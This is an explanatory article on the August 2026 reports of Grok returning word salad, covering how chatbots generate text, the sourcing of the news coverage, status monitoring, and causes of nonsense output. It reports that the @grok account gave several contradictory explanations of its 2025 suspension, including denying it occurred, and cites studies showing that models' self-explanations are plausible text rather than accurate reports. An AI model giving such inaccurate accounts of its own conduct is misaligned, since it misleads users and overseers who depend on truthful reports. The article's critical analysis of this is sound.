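# Grok's gibberish responses of August 2026

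## What is Grok, and how does a chatbot produce an answer?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. The name also refers to the large language models behind the chatbot, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. xAI first released Grok to a limited group of users of the social network X in November 2023, and has since made it available through websites, phone apps, cars and developer tools. In the week of 17 August 2026, some people who asked Grok questions received strings of unrelated words.

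### Owner and names

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk announced the purchase on 2 February and tied it to a plan for data centres in space, according to *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW. Citing people familiar with the matter, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put xAI's share of the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation at $250 billion.

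The company kept its old name for another five months. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April, users still contracted with X.AI LLC. Musk revealed a new name in May, and on 6 July the company's account on X posted "We are now @SpaceXAI", a message that both Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) and Gizmodo (2026) reproduced. That post dates the change to July, although some accounts give August. Wheatley (2026) was using the new name on 8 July in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), from 12 August, also dates the change to July. In August the company's website still carried a copyright line under the old legal name, X.AI LLC.

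In October, President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", and Musk responded that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Musk gave no timetable, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published the next day as *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026). Less than a week after Musk's response, on 10 October, he posted a screenshot of the company's X account under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, which the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 covered in *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, is an agreement with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The developer was therefore SpaceXAI at the time of the gibberish, though pages from after October may use the newest name for events in August. All these names refer to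 the same company, xAI for short.

### Where Grok runs

Grok is available as a standalone chat assistant on grok.com and in phone apps for iOS and Android. On X, which xAI owns, users can chat with Grok in a tab, and the @grok account automatically replies in public to posts that mention it. xAI has also published statements through that account. Tesla began adding Grok to its cars in July 2025 as a chatbot with no control over the vehicle. Software developers can use an application programming interface (API) to send text from their own programs to Grok models and receive text back. The models are also used in xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, and in Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX finished buying on 14 August 2026.

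Grok's terms also depend on how people use it. SpaceXSI's October consumer terms cover people who use Grok directly, X's terms cover those who use it on X, and a separate agreement covers developers and businesses that use the API.

The technical separation matters more for the events of August. xAI can connect each product to a different model, give that model different standing instructions, and run it on different machines. In 2025 xAI began to publish some of its instructions to Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with one file for the chat assistant and another for the @grok account. Outsiders can see far less of the machines. Subscribers may also get a different model from free users in the same app. A fault can spoil answers on grok.com while the API works normally, or the other way round, so a complaint that "Grok is broken" is hard to interpret without knowing which product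 the user was using.

### The models of July and August 2026

xAI released two models in the six weeks before the complaints. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, the company's first major launch after SpaceX's stock-market listing in June. xAI presented it as a workhorse for coding, writing and office tasks, Wheatley reported, and offered it at first through Grok Build, Cursor and the API. Grok 4.6 followed on Wednesday 12 August, with more emphasis on long jobs that a model carries out over many steps.

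The gibberish appeared about a week after the newer model's release, but the release announcement gives little reason to blame that model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists the model as available in Cursor, in Grok Build, through the API and through partners such as OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare, which give developers access to models. It does not mention grok.com, the phone apps or X. xAI may have moved Grok 4.6 into those products over the following days, but the announcement is no evidence that it did. Older models also stayed in service, including Grok 4.3 from April and Grok 4.20 from February. A person who saw nonsense in a Grok chat that week could have been using any of at least four models.

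Each release follows training, the process that gives a model its abilities. Grok 4.6 had a longer supplemental training run than its predecessor, on material that included model-generated data for reasoning and technical concepts. It then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests paired with good responses. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to produce these examples and automated checks to filter out problematic ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

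Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, so a chatbot does not deteriorate with use or acquire faults from its conversations. If a chatbot answers sensibly one day and writes nonsense the next, the likely causes are the text it was given, the software and hardware that run the model, or a switch by the operator to different weights.

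### From question to answer

Suppose someone opens grok.com and types "What is the capital of Australia?" The operator's software puts a system prompt before the question, which is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, about matters such as tone, today's date, the tools available and the requests to refuse. Any earlier exchanges in the conversation come next, then the new question, with special markers separating the parts. If the product searches the web or X, the results go into the same text. The model receives all of this as a single document. The system prompt affects the output only because the model has been trained to follow instructions in that position. The operator can change the prompt by editing its text, without retraining the model.

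The software then cuts the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The software splits a rarer word, such as the Sydney place name Woolloomooloo, into several pieces. Every token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the network works only with those numbers. Grok-1, whose weights xAI released to the public in March 2024, had a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. xAI also charges developers by the token. Grok 4.6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

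The network passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score reflects how well that token would continue the text. If the answer so far is "The capital of Australia is", the token for "Canberra" scores very high and "Sydney" much lower. Even "bicycle" gets a score, though a very low one. A standard calculation converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To use invented figures, "Canberra" might get 97 per cent and "Sydney" 1 per cent, with the remaining 2 per cent spread over all the other tokens.

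Next the software picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling. With these figures, it would produce "Canberra" about 97 times in 100. Always picking the most likely token tends to make text repetitive, so most chatbots keep some randomness, controlled by settings such as temperature. SpaceXSI warns users in its terms that artificial intelligence is "probabilistic in nature". The same question can therefore produce different answers. Someone who gets a bad reply may get a good one by trying again, which makes it hard for anyone else to reproduce a failure from a screenshot.

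The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, then runs the longer text through the network to score candidates for the next token. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds. The cycle stops when sampling picks a special token that marks the end of the answer, or when the text reaches a length limit. Models that reason before they answer generate their reasoning in the same way, often without showing all of it to the user.

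Each token becomes part of the input for the next round, so an early mistake affects what follows. If the sampling step happens to pick "Sydney", the network has to continue a sentence that already contains the error. It may then correct the mistake, or it may add plausible details about Sydney as the seat of government. Nothing in the basic cycle checks the text for grammar or truth. The sentences are coherent because tokens that fit get higher scores, and the sampling step is more likely to pick tokens with higher scores.

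The serving system is the hardware and software that do this work for users. When a question arrives, a router sends it to a group of machines that hold the right model. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the weights among several, and the chips exchange partial results during each round. The machines process questions from many users in batches, which saves money. They also store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Separate code samples the tokens, and other code turns the chosen numbers back into text and sends it to the screen, sometimes after a filter checks for forbidden content.

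Operators can run the same model in more than one such arrangement. The faster variant of Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI sells at twice the standard price, may be an example. Capacity is limited, and SpaceXAI reserves the right to restrict use of the service "to accommodate system resources or usage needs". A popular chatbot needs many groups of machines working in parallel, so two people who ask about Australia in the same minute may get their answers from different hardware. If one group develops a defect, only the users whose questions the router sends there will see it.

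## What happened in August 2026, and how many users were affected?

The first dated complaints come from the morning of Wednesday 19 August 2026, a week after xAI released Grok 4.6. People who made ordinary requests got back strings of English words with no grammar or connection to their requests. TechCrunch reported the complaints on 20 August, and Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* followed later that day. The @grok account also replied to one of the complaints that day, calling the output a temporary glitch.

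The people who spoke to TechCrunch noticed the problem on Wednesday, but it may have begun earlier. On Thursday, Gizmodo described some gibberish on Reddit as coming from "recent days", which could mean as early as the start of the week.

Coverage continued for several days. The French technology site Begeek published *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) on 22 August, and the Indian-American news site The American Bazaar published *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) on 24 August. Both described the fault as if it were still going on, but neither mentioned a specific event later than the @grok reply. The documented failures therefore cover about two days, and these articles are poor evidence that Grok was still producing gibberish on 24 August.

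No one has established when the gibberish responses stopped. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, lists the problem as resolved but gives no date for the repair. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Web* (2026), an outside log of changes to grok.com's code, reports no official release notes in the 1 September version, and so no announcement of a fix. This is weak evidence either way, because engineers can repair the machines that run a model without changing the website's code.

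### What users saw

In the best-known example, a user asked for a PDF and Grok returned several paragraphs of disconnected words, including "two for planets can practical and often cheese". A member of Grok's Reddit forum who had typed only "balls" received a reply that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Another reply contained "people stable stage right professional on steel", and a third opened with the one-word sentence "skin."

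Text like this, made of real words in no meaningful order, is called word salad. It is easier to notice than the more familiar chatbot error, a false statement in fluent English. The words are common and correctly spelled. The fifteen that Gizmodo printed from the PDF reply include several that normally help hold a sentence together ("and" three times, "for", "it" and "your"), but they don't form a meaningful sentence.

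One user instead complained that the source links in an answer led to sites about reinforcement learning research, the field behind one of the methods xAI uses to train Grok. Begeek described a chain of such links and interpreted them as a sign of a fault in how Grok generates text. That may be right, but a broken search or citation feature could also attach the wrong links to a sound answer, and none of the three articles describes the text around the links. It is safer to treat the links as a possible second symptom than as another case of word salad.

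The published examples do not include the model, the type of account, the length of the conversation or the exact time of the reply, all of which an engineer would want to know. The missing history matters for the one-word prompt because the system prompt and any earlier exchanges would also have been part of the input.

### Who reported what

PULSE's *Grok keeps sending gibberish responses to users* (2026), published by an automated news tracker on 21 August, counted five articles from five "independent" news sources: TechCrunch, Gizmodo, Bitcoin World, BigGo's finance site and the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. The articles were not five separate investigations. Gizmodo credited TechCrunch with the PDF example, the strange links and the accounts of when the trouble began, then added the posts from Reddit. BigGo's headline mentioned "planets" and "cheese", which shows that it was using the same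 PDF example. It also referred to "PDF requests", although Gizmodo had described a single user's request.

Begeek and The American Bazaar both reported that the fault had not shown up in Grok on X and that refreshing the page did not always clear it. Gizmodo's article includes neither point. The two reports are in different languages, but they may not be independent, because they share other details. Both mention the departure of at least 50 researchers and engineers, and both describe the model xAI released in July as its latest, with a promise of "Opus" quality at lower cost.

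That last point was wrong. The July model was Grok 4.5. At its launch, Musk called it "an Opus-class model", comparing it to a model family from the rival company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 was newer, and The American Bazaar had even covered its release on 13 August, in Ramesh's *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* (2026). When two writers make the same mistake in the same context, they have probably taken it from a common source, so their agreement about X and about refreshing is better read as one report repeated than as two separate findings.

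Details also changed in the retelling. According to Gizmodo, users told TechCrunch that they first noticed the fault on something called Grok Lite. Begeek said it occurred mainly on Grok Lite, which is a stronger claim because a fault first noticed in one place can later appear elsewhere. An unsigned rewrite on the site News One defined Grok Lite as the free tier and said reports came from North America and Europe, but gave no source for either statement.

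The only first-hand evidence in the coverage is what users told TechCrunch, what others posted on Reddit, TechCrunch's own attempt to trigger the fault, and the reply from the @grok account. The users' reports are enough to establish that the gibberish occurred, because several people posted similar output at about the same time, and TechCrunch and Gizmodo drew on different complaints.

### What was Grok Lite?

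xAI did have a product with nearly that name. In March 2026 Musk posted a screenshot of a subscription called SuperGrok Lite for $10 a month, a third of the price of the ordinary SuperGrok plan. Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026) reported that xAI was testing it with selected users and would probably offer it worldwide later in the year. Subscribers would get chats twice as long as on the free tier, one AI agent, and a limited number of images and short, low-resolution videos. Dwayne Cubbins, who covered the plan for the technology site PiunikaWeb, could not find it on offer in India. Neither account mentions a separate model for its subscribers' chats.

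It is unclear whether xAI was still selling the Lite plan in August. When Tools.us.org checked xAI's prices on 5 November for *Grok Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, the options were Free, Plus at $8, Premium at $30 and Super at $100. The Lite name therefore disappeared from the price list sometime between March and November.

Users may instead have used "Grok Lite" to mean the free service, as News One assumed. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated on 6 July, mentions a free tier and SuperGrok but not "Grok Lite". It also says that paying users who use up their weekly allowance can keep chatting within the free tier's limits. If "Grok Lite" meant free access, some of the people on it could therefore have been paying customers.

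"Lite" is also a common label for a smaller, cheaper model, but there is no sign that xAI had a model by that name. A guide from AI Toolbox, current to October, lists Grok 4.7, 4.6, 4.5, 4.3 and 4.20 and a coding model called Grok Build 0.1. The grok.com release notes from 18 July to 15 August, copied by Tech Dev Notes, mention a model picker and several subscription products, none of them called Lite. A temporary test or an informal label inside the app might not appear in either source.

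The $10 plan is the closest match, since a subscriber could easily shorten "SuperGrok Lite" to "Grok Lite", but the evidence is inconclusive. If the fault was confined to that plan, it could have affected only its subscribers, whereas a fault in the free tier could have affected anyone with an account.

### How widespread was the fault?

Gizmodo described five cases, two from TechCrunch and three from Reddit. They may involve fewer than five people, because someone who contacted TechCrunch could also have posted on Reddit. Begeek wrote that the forum had filled with complaints but gave no number. The true total could be far larger than five, because people who get one bad reply often ask again instead of reporting it.

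Two outages from the same summer were much better documented. Notebookcheck's *Grok is currently down for thousands of users* reports that on 4 August, complaints about Grok on Downdetector, a site where people report service failures, reached 1,605 against a usual level of 4. Bell's (2026) *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that xAI apologised in early September for another outage that affected Grok. Gizmodo, Begeek and The American Bazaar gave no comparable count for the gibberish, and the @grok reply pointed to a status page that showed no incidents. Outages are easier to detect, though, because monitoring software can register that a server has stopped responding, while a server that returns nonsense on time may look healthy.

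The lack of reports from X is more informative. The @grok account often replies under posts that many people are reading, so gibberish there would have drawn attention quickly, whereas private chats on grok.com become public only if a user shares them. The @grok account was therefore probably unaffected, or nearly so, even if all the coverage on this point goes back to one article. The evidence is weaker for the private Grok tab inside X.

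TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. Begeek took unsuccessful attempts to reproduce it as a sign that the problem affected a small subset of users. The strength of that evidence depends on how Grok's failures were distributed and on the number of tests, which neither Gizmodo nor The American Bazaar gave.

Suppose that 1 per cent of all replies were gibberish and that each reply failed independently of the others. Each prompt would then have a 99 per cent chance of getting a normal reply, and a reporter who tried fifty prompts would have a 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, chance of seeing nothing wrong. The table shows the chance of missing the fault for several failure rates.

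| Share of replies that fail | 10 tests | 50 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, fifty clean tests would make a failure rate above about 6 per cent unlikely, because at that rate fifty tests would produce at least one bad reply about 95 per cent of the time. By the same standard, ten clean tests would rule out only rates above about 26 per cent. A failure rate below 6 per cent could still be a serious problem. At a hypothetical service that sends ten million replies a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100,000 bad replies daily.

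The assumption of independence may well be false. If xAI ran a model on 100 equal groups of machines and one group produced only gibberish, 1 per cent of replies across the service would fail, as before. The table would still apply if the router chose a group independently for each question. But operators often send a user's later messages back to the same machines, which hold stored results from earlier in the conversation. A reporter who ran all fifty tests in one long chat would then have a 99 per cent chance of reaching a working group and seeing every test succeed, so the fifty tests would provide hardly more information than one.

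A fault tied to accounts would have the same effect. If the gibberish appeared only with a certain subscription, or with a trial feature that xAI had switched on for some users, a reporter without it could test for a week and find nothing. A fault that comes and goes may also be absent during the test. A useful attempt to reproduce the gibberish would use several accounts on different plans and start many new chats throughout the day.

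Some users complained that they still got gibberish after refreshing several times, which hints that the failures clustered. If 1 per cent of replies failed independently, three bad replies in a row would happen once in a million attempts. One such complaint could be bad luck, since a popular chatbot has enough users to produce rare events and forums collect reports of them, but several in the same week would be hard to explain by chance.

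Some of these stories have a simpler explanation, however, because reloading a web page may only display the stored reply again. If the user asks again in the same chat, the model's input can include the earlier gibberish, which may make another bad reply more likely. Repeated gibberish in one conversation therefore does not count as several separate failures, and it does not prove that a particular machine or account was at fault.

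Clustering also changes how many people a given failure rate affects. Suppose 1 per cent of all replies fail and each user asks 20 questions. If the failures are independent, about 18 per cent of users will see at least one bad reply, and most of them will see only one. If one group of machines in a hundred is broken and each user stays with one group, only 1 per cent of users will see any gibberish, but they will see it every time. The stories of repeated failure fit the second pattern better. xAI would have to count the bad replies in its records and the accounts that received them to tell which pattern occurred, and it has published neither figure.

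## Did xAI explain the fault, and can a chatbot explain its own?

The only known explanation of the gibberish is a four-sentence reply that the @grok account posted on Thursday 20 August 2026, which The American Bazaar printed in full. The reply called the output "a rare temporary generation glitch" and said xAI's status page listed all Grok services as operational, with no incidents. It advised the user to start a new chat or regenerate the answer, and apologized. It did not identify a cause, since "generation glitch" means only that something went wrong while Grok was generating text.

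No later explanation from xAI or its staff is known, and none of the coverage mentions a later status page notice about the gibberish.

### Who wrote the reply?

News outlets disagreed about whether the reply came from xAI or its chatbot. The American Bazaar presented it as a company statement, and Begeek put it under a heading about xAI acknowledging the problem. The OECD database entry also attributed the acknowledgement to xAI. Gizmodo treated the reply as chatbot output and compared asking a chatbot about its own malfunction to "asking a dog to do math".

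The evidence behind the reply depends on who wrote it. An engineer could have called the fault rare after counting bad replies in the company's logs, and temporary after learning of a repair. A language model could have used the same two words because they are common in apologies for software faults. In that case, the reply is not evidence of how many people the fault affected or when it ended.

The @grok account carries both the chatbot's automatic answers and statements from xAI. The automatic answers are often under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. In July 2025, xAI used the account to explain Grok's antisemitic posts. That statement, excerpted by Willison (2025), gives dates, uses "we" and describes experiments.

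The August 2026 reply looks more like an automatic answer, because it is about 240 characters long, responds to one user's complaint and mentions no investigation. However, an employee could also have written a short, informal reply. Only xAI's own records could show for certain whether the post came from the automatic system or from a person logged in to the account. Outsiders would have to rely on weaker evidence. For example, if the user had tagged @grok and the answer arrived within seconds, software almost certainly wrote it. If a named employee had repeated the explanation, it would have counted as the company's own, whoever wrote the reply.

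xAI has explained other faults in that way. In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported. Two weeks after the gibberish, the company apologised in its own name for the outage of 3 September, as Bell reported. The Russian technology site iXBT traced that outage to a computing centre in Memphis, in an article by Jin (2026), *«Мы принимаем меры, чтобы это больше не повторилось»*.

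### What a chatbot can see of its own fault

When a user posts a screenshot of gibberish from grok.com and asks @grok what happened, the model has only the system prompt, the thread, perhaps some search results and whatever it learned in training. An engineer would instead look up which machines handled the failed request, which model version they were running, the sampling settings and what had changed that day. That information is in xAI's logs. The company could give Grok access to them, but there is no public sign that it has.

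The model that answers may not be the one that failed. Users reported the gibberish on grok.com, but the explanation came from X, where Grok seemed to be working normally. The copy of the model that wrote it had probably never processed the failed request, and it had no more information about the failure than anyone else who read the complaint.

The model then answers this question as it would any other. Its training text is likely to include many customer-service messages that apologise, call a problem temporary and suggest trying again. Such words get high scores after a complaint, whether or not they are true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such answers to confabulation, in which people with certain brain injuries sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* illustrates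 the problem with an invented story that ChatGPT had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more controlled setting. Six leading models tried to identify which text a teenager had written. The researchers then told them the answer and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up for the error in only 4 of 603 sessions. Some were very self-critical, but the study found that this did not lead to correction. It concluded that self-explanation is better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how a model reached its judgement.

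An answer produced this way can still be correct. If the software searched the web before replying to the complaint, the results could have included xAI's status page, and the model could have copied its contents accurately. An archived copy of the page from 20 August would confirm or refute that part of the reply. The advice may also have been good, because a new chat removes any earlier gibberish from the model's input, and the router may send the chat to different machines. The claim that a retry "usually" works is harder to defend, because it requires some knowledge of how often retries worked.

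### The suspension of August 2025

A year earlier, the @grok account had given several incompatible explanations when users asked why it had been suspended. X suspended the account on Monday 11 August 2025, and users said it was back within half an hour. X gave no official explanation, according to *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), an AFP report published by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. Gizmodo counted at least three explanations from the chatbot, Al-Sibai's *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* reported more variants, and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM added two from replies in other languages.

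| Explanation in @grok replies | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Grok had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza | RTHK, Gizmodo, Al-Sibai |
| Grok had made inappropriate posts, and X had rules against hate speech | Gizmodo, Al-Sibai |
| Grok had quoted statistics on homicide by race (in French) | BOOM |
| There had been bugs or mass reports from users (in Portuguese) | BOOM |
| X had never suspended the account | Gizmodo, Al-Sibai |

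There is better evidence that Grok gave conflicting accounts of its suspension than there is for any of the reasons it gave. Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the Gaza explanation, although AFP quoted the same answer, and Al-Sibai could not find the original post that supposedly led to the suspension. Gizmodo reproduced two @grok posts from the same day, one confirming the suspension and the other denying it. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", as The Hill also reported. He did not explain what the error was.

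A model can go wrong by relying on the information in front of it. In one denial, Grok wrote that a suspended account would be unable to answer. It was reasonable to infer that the account was active at that moment, but this did not rule out a suspension that had already ended. Other replies were more elaborate. In one, Grok blamed a July update that it said had loosened its filters, leading to blunt comments on Gaza and then to hate-speech flags. The detail makes the story sound informed, but the model could have assembled it from news reports and posts about Grok.

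Reporters can also present such a reply as a company's position. Gizmodo's article appears to attribute to X the explanation that the suspension was for "inappropriate posts", but the only source it quotes for the phrase is a @grok reply.

Repeating a question is an easy way to test a chatbot's explanation. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because a model can give the same plausible story every time. Coverage of the August 2026 gibberish contains only one reply, so there is nothing to compare it with.

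### Can models report on their own workings?

The suspension was decided outside the model. Researchers have studied whether a model can describe the computation that produces its answers, with mixed results.

The experiments closest to a server fault concern temperature, the setting that controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. The operator's software applies it after the network has computed the token scores. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) first asked Google's Gemini for its temperature. It usually answered, wrongly, that it had no such setting. They then had it write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini could judge this correctly, which they accepted as a "lightweight" form of introspection.

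In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argued that such a success meant little if an outsider could make the same guess from the same sentence. They tested four models from OpenAI and Google at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. The prompts asked for a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Each model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged whether sentences came from a low or high setting, including some sentences by other models. They were no more accurate than chance, and did no better on their own temperature than on another model's.

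Other experiments give more support for limited self-knowledge. They alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models when a prompt asked about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection and identified the concept, and did so before the word had appeared in its answer.

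Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The results depended heavily on the question asked. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt mattered even more for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The researchers altered the stored results from an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the alteration before asking the model about it. With a simple question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an alteration and 0.2 per cent without one. When they added a document about how a model might detect such changes, the figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. Measurements inside the network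 showed a clear signal that weakened in the last few layers, so a model may answer "no" even when the change is detectable in its activations. However, the document cut the accuracy of a larger Llama model from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and three small models had to name the position or answer "none". The models found the right position in 44, 54 and 66 per cent of trials on average, against 10 per cent for random guessing. When there was nothing to find, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials. Zou and colleagues cite some critics who interpret results of this kind as general anomaly detection rather than introspection, though even that would be useful for diagnosing a fault.

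But these experiments used patterns with a meaning, such as "bread" or "justice", whereas a broken chip or a software error could disturb the activations in a meaningless way. Zou and colleagues found that their models located random disturbances of the same size less often than chance. Opus 4.1 detected random patterns in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were stronger than the concept patterns. However, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Fornasiere and colleagues reporting that models recognise random noise in their activations. Lindsey's models also often produced garbled text at high injection strengths, and a model in that state would have difficulty describing the fault in a readable sentence.

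A model could not fully explain a server fault even if it had perfect knowledge of its own activations. Suppose the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 97 per cent, but broken sampling code picks "bicycle". The activations up to that point are normal, so they contain no sign of the fault. In the next round, "bicycle" is part of the input, and the model might recognise it as a mistake. Lindsey tested something similar by inserting the word "bread" into a model's answer. When asked, the model called the word an accident, but it called it intentional if Lindsey also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations. A model may therefore be able to recognise that a word was not its own choice, but someone would still have to examine the sampling code to find out why the word appeared.

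### Why a status page can miss gibberish

A status page lists a company's services and any incidents the company has declared. An incident appears there only if a person or program detects it and the company decides to publish it. xAI's page can include faults that affect only part of a product. On 4 December 2026, it carried a notice that image generation in a product called Grok Bot was "currently degraded" while other features remained available, according to IsAIDownNow's *Grok problems on 4 December 2026* (2026). xAI also said in the notice that it had found the cause and was rolling out a fix. The company could have posted a similar notice about gibberish on grok.com.

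Gibberish can get past automatic monitoring, which usually checks whether servers respond, how long they take and how many requests end in an error. Software can easily count failures like those in the September outage, when users saw a message that the model was unavailable (McNeal, 2026, *Is Grok not working for you?*).

An operator can check a chatbot's output by regularly sending it test questions with known answers, such as the capital of Australia. Like a reporter's tests, these can miss a fault that affects only some machines. If one group of machines in 100 is broken, 60 tests sent to random groups have about a 55 per cent chance of missing it. But an operator, unlike a reporter, can send a question to every group, so one round of tests would find any group that always failed. It is not known which of these checks xAI uses.

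If the status page did show no incidents on 20 August, xAI may not have noticed the gibberish, or it may have known and decided the fault was too small to list. Which is more likely depends partly on who wrote the @grok reply. An employee who wrote it would have known about the gibberish while the page still showed no incidents, but the model could have posted it without anyone at xAI noticing the complaint.

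## What can make a language model write nonsense?

An error in almost any step of producing an answer can turn the text into nonsense. The fault can be in the prompt, the model's weights, the chips, the cache, the sampling code or the code that turns numbers back into words. Different faults tend to produce different kinds of nonsense, so the text gives some evidence about the cause, but rarely enough to identify it.

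### Kinds of bad output

Language models can produce several kinds of bad output. Word salad consists of real words in no meaningful order. Garbled text contains broken characters, stray symbols or pieces of words. In endless repetition, the model repeats the same phrase or letter until the answer reaches its length limit. An answer can also be fluent and look normal but be false.

In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 publicly reported bugs in five programs that run language models. Crashes were the most common symptom, at 65 per cent. Wrong output tokens appeared in 102 cases. Of these, 37 had garbled characters, 20 had meaningless text, 15 had answers of abnormal length and 13 had repetition. In the other 17, the output varied between set-ups even with all randomness switched off.

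Fluent errors are probably more common than these counts suggest, because fewer people report them. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved bugs that lowered the quality of answers without any error message in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving programs. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model correctly worked out the price of each item in a sandwich order, then gave a total of $100 instead of $29. Most users would have taken this for an ordinary chatbot error. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the mistake in the code for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.

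Repetition and word salad can have opposite causes. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, and each repeat makes the next one more likely. Word salad appears when the software keeps choosing tokens that don't fit.

### How temperature changes the odds

If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

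p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. A higher temperature T shrinks the differences between scores. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the token with the highest score gets all the probability as T approaches zero, and every token becomes equally likely as T grows without limit.

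Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the one right token scores 15 while the other 99,999 score 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the wrong tokens add 99,999 to the sum at any temperature. At a temperature of 1, the right token adds exp(15), or about 3.27 million, which gives it a probability of 97 per cent. At a temperature of 2, it adds exp(7.5), or about 1,808, and its probability falls to 1.8 per cent. Each wrong token then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, but together they are 55 times as likely as the right one.

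Operators can limit this damage by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, such as 50. The table shows both methods applied to the example.

| Temperature | Chance of the right token, whole vocabulary | Chance of the right token, top 50 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 97.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 18.1% | 99.8% |
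| 2 | 1.8% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 75.2% |

A related method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95 per cent. At T = 1 it would keep only the right token. If the software applied it after the temperature, at T = 2 it would keep about 95,000 tokens and offer almost no protection.

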